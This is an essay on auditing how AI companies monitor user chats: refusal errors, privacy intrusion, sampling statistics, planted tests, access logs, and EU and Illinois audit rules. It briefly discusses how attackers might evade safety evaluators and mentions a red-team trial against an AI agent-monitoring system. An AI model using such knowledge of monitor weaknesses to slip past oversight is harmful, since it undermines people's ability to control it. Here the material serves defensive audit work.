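An audit should check both which messages a company refuses and what records it keeps, because either check alone can miss a problem. If an AI company let every message through but kept a score for each one on the user's account forever, an auditor who sent it 1,000 harmless chemistry questions and counted the refusals would find none and miss the stored scores. A company that refused every question about chemicals, even from a chemistry teacher, would pass an inspection of its records if it deleted everything immediately.

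A monitoring system can document its scores very well and still read a great many conversations. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that scores about 50,000 records a day from a retailer's chatbots for qualities such as helpfulness. It stores each score with the evaluator model and the version of the instructions used, so an auditor could trace any score to the prompt behind it. Four people also labelled 12,980 records without knowing which model had scored them. But the software reads the conversations of customers and staff in bulk, and it discards records that lack a user ID. The retailer has good reason to check whether its chatbots are helpful, but an auditor who looked only at the documentation would not ask why the software needs user IDs.

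Fixing one failure can make the other worse. If staff review every flag, fewer innocent people lose their accounts, but staff read more private text. An audit that measured only wrongful bans would show the improvement but miss the loss of privacy.

### Six checks

| Check | Possible over-restriction | Possible intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the evaluator's instructions with the published policy | Stricter wording than the public version | A subject that the policy doesn't mention |
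| Read random flagged and unflagged conversations | Flags on harmless requests | Flags on subjects outside the stated purpose |
| Compare errors by language and group | More refusals for one group | More human reading of one group's chats |
| Inspect access logs and deletion | No evidence left for an appeal | Unexplained access, surviving copies |
| Trace police referrals and appeals | Wrongful bans that nobody reversed | Reports below the company's own threshold |
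| Review every change of scope | A jump in false flags | A new use for old scores |

The auditor should start with the evaluator in use, because the published policy may describe an older or milder one. If the evaluator takes its policy as text, the auditor can copy the live prompt, threshold and list of labels and compare them with the public version. Weng and colleagues found that small changes in wording can change verdicts, so the auditor should also run the evaluator with each wording on the same few hundred conversations and see where the verdicts differ.

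A probe's scope comes from its training examples rather than written instructions, so the auditor has to read a sample of those examples and see which ones the company labelled harmful. For evaluators that run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), attestation can prove that the auditor's copy matches the live program.

The evaluator's own explanations deserve less trust. In a test by Liu and colleagues, a language model rated at most 87.73% of the explanations that REALGUARD writes for auditors as acceptable. A separate component writes these explanations, so they can sound reasonable without giving the real cause of the flag.

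### How many conversations must an auditor read?

To estimate precision, the auditor reads a random sample of flagged conversations and counts how many really break the policy. With 95% confidence, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *p* is the share of flags that are right and *n* is the number of flags in the sample. The margin is widest when *p* is 50%. For 1,000 flags it is then 3.1 percentage points. If only 8% of the flags are right, it is 1.7 points.

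An auditor can estimate how many violations the monitor missed by reading a random sample of the conversations it did not flag. If a share *q* of all unflagged conversations break the policy, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no violation is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. An auditor who reads 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations and finds no violation can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of all unflagged conversations break the policy.

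Even 0.1% of a billion conversations is a million. The figure is also a share of unflagged conversations, so it doesn't measure what share of violations the evaluator missed. Suppose a billion conversations include 1,000 real threats and the evaluator catches none of them. A sample of 3,000 unflagged conversations would still contain no threat 99.7% of the time, and the evaluator would pass the audit.

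If the evaluator caught 950 of the 1,000, the auditor would have to read about 60 million unflagged conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50 it missed. At three minutes per conversation, this would take 1,500 people a full year.

### Finding what a random sample can't

For rare threats, the auditor can plant test conversations that break the policy. An evaluator that catches 300 out of 300 probably misses fewer than 1% of similar conversations. Real attackers may use disguises the auditor didn't think of, so the tests should include new attempts to get past the evaluator as well as a fixed list.

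The auditor can also read more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold for a flag. If there were a million of these, a clean sample of 3,000 would put an upper limit of about 1,000 on the number of misses among them, compared with the limit of a million from a clean sample of all unflagged conversations. This extra reading would not find a well-disguised request that scored close to zero.

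Auditors can also use reports from outside the company to estimate what share of attackers the evaluator catches. Suppose victims and police identify 50 attackers, and the evaluator had already flagged 40 of them. This suggests that it catches about 80% of attackers. If it has flagged 80 confirmed attackers in all, there were probably about 100. The 80% figure is too high if attackers whom nobody reports are also better at hiding from the evaluator, which seems likely.

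After an attack, the auditor should also check what happened once the evaluator had flagged the user. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a test of the evaluator alone would have found nothing wrong.

Comparing languages also takes more than one random sample. If a language accounts for 2% of flags, a sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 of them, and the margin of error for that language could be 22 points. The auditor should draw a separate sample for each language. Since nearly all conversations are harmless, the false positive rate is roughly

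share of conversations flagged × (1 − precision).

Software can count the flags, so people need to read only the sample. If the evaluator flags 0.05% of English conversations and 0.2% of Arabic ones, and 20% of the flags are correct in each language, the false positive rates are 0.04% for English and 0.16% for Arabic. The auditor must also compare how often the evaluator misses cases in each language.

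The company shouldn't start recording users' ethnicity or religion just to allow such comparisons. The auditor can instead send pairs of test messages that mean the same thing in different dialects, or that differ only in the religion they mention.

### How can auditors avoid becoming another group of readers?

Reading 1,000 flagged and 3,000 unflagged conversations takes about 200 hours, or five weeks for one person. Reading this sample is a small intrusion compared with what the company's own staff may read, but the people in it did not agree to have their conversations read.

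Software should draw the sample of conversations and remove account names. The auditor can read the sample on the company's premises, without taking copies, and open only as much of each conversation as they need to make the judgement. The company should log the auditor's access the same way it logs employees' access. People with embarrassing or criminal chats would seldom volunteer for an audit, so relying on volunteers would make the results look too good, although it would avoid the problem of consent.

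An auditor could have its own model read a much larger sample inside a TEE and release only the totals. But that model might make the same mistakes as the evaluator, so people would still have to check some of its work.

For customers with zero data retention, the company has no stored text to sample, and keeping some for the auditor would defeat the purpose of zero retention. Planted conversations are a better method for these customers. If the customer stores the text, its own staff could draw the sample and report the counts.

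### Records, referrals and bans

Every time an employee opens a user's chat, the log should link to the case that required it. Software can list entries with no linked case, along with any account that one employee keeps opening. This might catch someone who behaves like the Florida police officer accused of tracking his estranged wife.

To test deletion, the auditor can enter an invented phrase in chats on several hundred test accounts, delete the chats and wait until the company's deletion deadline has passed. Then the auditor searches the databases, backups and evaluator logs for the phrase. The auditor should also check for scores and labels on the test accounts, because those can remain after the text is deleted.

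Referrals to the police are few enough to check in full. For each one, the auditor can ask whether the evidence met the company's threshold, who made the decision and what the police found. The auditor should also sample the cases that reviewers considered but did not refer.

An auditor could not review every ban, but by re-examining 1,000 random ones could estimate the share that were mistaken to within about two or three percentage points. That share can't be worked out from Anthropic's published figures. The company reversed about 11% of the bans that users appealed in the first half of 2026. If the same share of all 11.4 million bans were wrong, 1.2 million accounts would have lost access by mistake. The true number could be far lower, because innocent users are more likely to appeal.

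Changes of scope need a record of who approved them, when and why. The auditor can run the old and new versions of the evaluator on the same conversations and count the additional flags. A company can also widen its monitoring without changing the evaluator, by keeping scores longer or giving another team access to them, so the record should cover those changes too.

### What the EU's complaint and audit rules reach

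The Digital Services Act (DSA) already gives users of some online services several of these protections. The text published by the Council of the EU sets them out as follows:

| Article | Protection | Services covered | Does it reach private AI chats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Reasons for a removal or suspension, including any use of automation | Hosting services | Only if the chatbot counts as hosting |
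| 20 | Free complaints for at least six months, with qualified staff supervising the decisions | Online platforms | Probably not |
| 21 | An independent body to settle disputes, though its decisions don't bind either side | Online platforms | Probably not |
| 37 | An independent audit at least once a year | Very large platforms and search engines | Unsettled for ChatGPT |

Articles 20 and 21 of the DSA probably don't apply to private chats with an AI, because they cover online platforms, which the DSA defines as services that store information and disseminate it to the public at the user's request. Article 17 requires a company to give reasons when it restricts a user, but not when it intrudes on her privacy by attaching a score to her account or having an employee read her chat.

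The audits have become relevant to AI companies only recently. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing risks to fundamental rights, including privacy. An auditor could therefore ask whether OpenAI has properly assessed the risks of its own monitoring.

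It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the audits will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the duties apply to its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, while many conversations involve no search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but note that the Commission designated Snapchat's social network and not its messaging service. If the same evaluators check searches and ordinary chats, auditors may still learn a good deal about both.

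Under the DSA, a company must give its auditors all relevant data, let them onto its premises and answer their questions. The auditors grade its compliance as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and the company has a month to respond to their recommendations. It must publish the report within three months of receiving it, though it may remove confidential information. A regulation from the European Commission (2023) sets out how auditors carry out the work.

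The DSA also requires yearly reports on automated moderation, including its accuracy and possible error rate. Very large platforms must break these figures down by official EU language. The paragraph requiring this breakdown does not mention search engines, so OpenAI may not have to publish one for ChatGPT, although it would be very useful there.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois, unlike California and New York, requires large AI developers to hire independent auditors every year, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement begins in 2028 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power.

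These audits won't do much for users' privacy. In the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final text, the auditor checks how a developer manages "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An evaluator that looks for biological weapons would be relevant as a safeguard, so the auditor would have reason to criticise it for missing an attacker, but not for blocking biologists or keeping their chats too long. Such an audit might even encourage more monitoring.

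Its rules for auditors are still worth copying. The auditor sees unredacted documents, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions would suit an audit of private chats well.

### Assessors who work inside the company

Auditors who visit once a year may miss changes the company makes between visits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving outside assessors continuous access to a company's systems, staff and documents, much like an employee's. The assessors would publish a detailed report at least every quarter.

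There have been two short trials. In March 2026, one person from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved, and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

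The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such assessors. Charnock and colleagues focus on companies' internal use of AI rather than users' privacy, but the method would also suit privacy audits. An assessor with access to the live systems has a better chance of noticing a second, undisclosed evaluator than one who only receives documents. The assessor should not also get an employee's access to users' chats unless a particular check requires it.

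### A report card for evaluators

Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card", a short template that the makers of safety tests for AI agents could use to report how stable their evaluator's verdicts are. It records the model version, the date of the audit and how the evaluator responds to changes in its policy. It also gives a score, calculated as

1 − *S* × (0.4Δ + 0.3(1 − *R*) + 0.3*U*),

with a minimum of zero. Δ is the extra share of verdicts that change when someone rewords the policy without changing its meaning. *R* is the share of changes that go in the expected direction when the policy becomes more lenient. *U* is the share of changed verdicts that involve clear cases and equivalent policies, and *S* is a scaling constant. The scores in the team's main test ranged from 0.70 down to 0.03.

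This would help an auditor reject an unstable evaluator, but the weights are a matter of judgement. The score also measures only consistency, so an evaluator that picked out a government's critics with perfect consistency could score 1. An AI company could fill in a similar card for each evaluator that monitors its users, adding what the evaluator looks for, its precision on real flags, its false positive rate in each language, and how long the company keeps the scores.

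### Rules an organisation can set for itself

An organisation can set its own rules for monitoring before a law requires them. If the chemistry teacher's school runs its own AI system, its rules could fit on one page. The first should state a narrow purpose, such as finding signs of self-harm and requests for help with weapons, because a broad one like "keeping our community safe" would permit almost anything. It should also forbid the head teacher to use the results to judge anyone's work.

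The school could delete unflagged chats within days. It should keep a flagged chat until the appeal deadline has passed, because a teacher with six months to appeal would struggle to contest the flag if the school deleted the chat after one month. If a reviewer rejects the flag, the school should remove it from her record.

A person should read the conversation before the school suspends an account or calls the police, preferably without seeing the evaluator's score first. An auditor can test whether the reviewer judges independently by adding 100 harmless conversations with high scores to the queue. A reviewer who upholds most of those scores is deferring to the evaluator.

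The school should also tell the teacher about any flag that it keeps or acts on, and let her appeal to someone who did not make the decision. It may need to delay the notice during a police investigation, but it should set an end date for the delay. Lack of notice is a common grievance. *Americans against behavioral surveillance at scale without psychosocial validation* (2026), an anonymous campaign page, complains that AI companies profile users' emotions without publishing error rates, telling the users or letting them appeal. The page offers little evidence about how the companies' classifiers work. Its complaint is also too sweeping, since Anthropic does hear appeals against bans, although users can't appeal against labels they don't know about.

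Finally, each search should expire after a year unless the school renews it. Whoever wants to keep it would have to show how many people it flagged and what good it did. Without an expiry date, a search added after one frightening incident could run for decades because nobody wants to be responsible for switching it off.

### Evasion and empty audits

Companies argue that disclosure helps people evade their evaluators, and this is true of some details. An attacker who knew the threshold and the training examples could practise until he avoided detection, and a table of the languages in which an evaluator misses most would also help him. Auditors and regulators should see these details immediately, while the public could see them after the company has fixed the weakness.

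Companies should not be free to redact the list of subjects they monitor for. A poisoner learns almost nothing from hearing that an AI company looks for poisoners, while ordinary users need the list to know whether the company is also looking for them. For other redactions, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the assessor tell readers whether the missing material affects the conclusions.

Audits can also become a formality. Under both the DSA and the Illinois law, the company pays its auditor, who may go easy on it in the hope of another contract. The DSA limits this risk by banning fees that depend on the audit's result and by making companies change auditors, but only after ten years. A regulator could reduce the risk further by choosing the auditor itself and charging the company.

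An auditor can also avoid awkward findings by checking that the company has a procedure without testing whether it works. Random samples and planted tests make this harder, as long as the auditor chooses them, because they produce numbers that another auditor can try to reproduce.

Even an honest auditor may only check whether a company follows its own policy, so a search under a vague heading such as "extremism" might pass. The auditor should publish how many people the evaluator flagged under each heading and what happened as a result. If a search flagged 40,000 people in a year and led to two justified bans, the public could see that it was hardly worth keeping.
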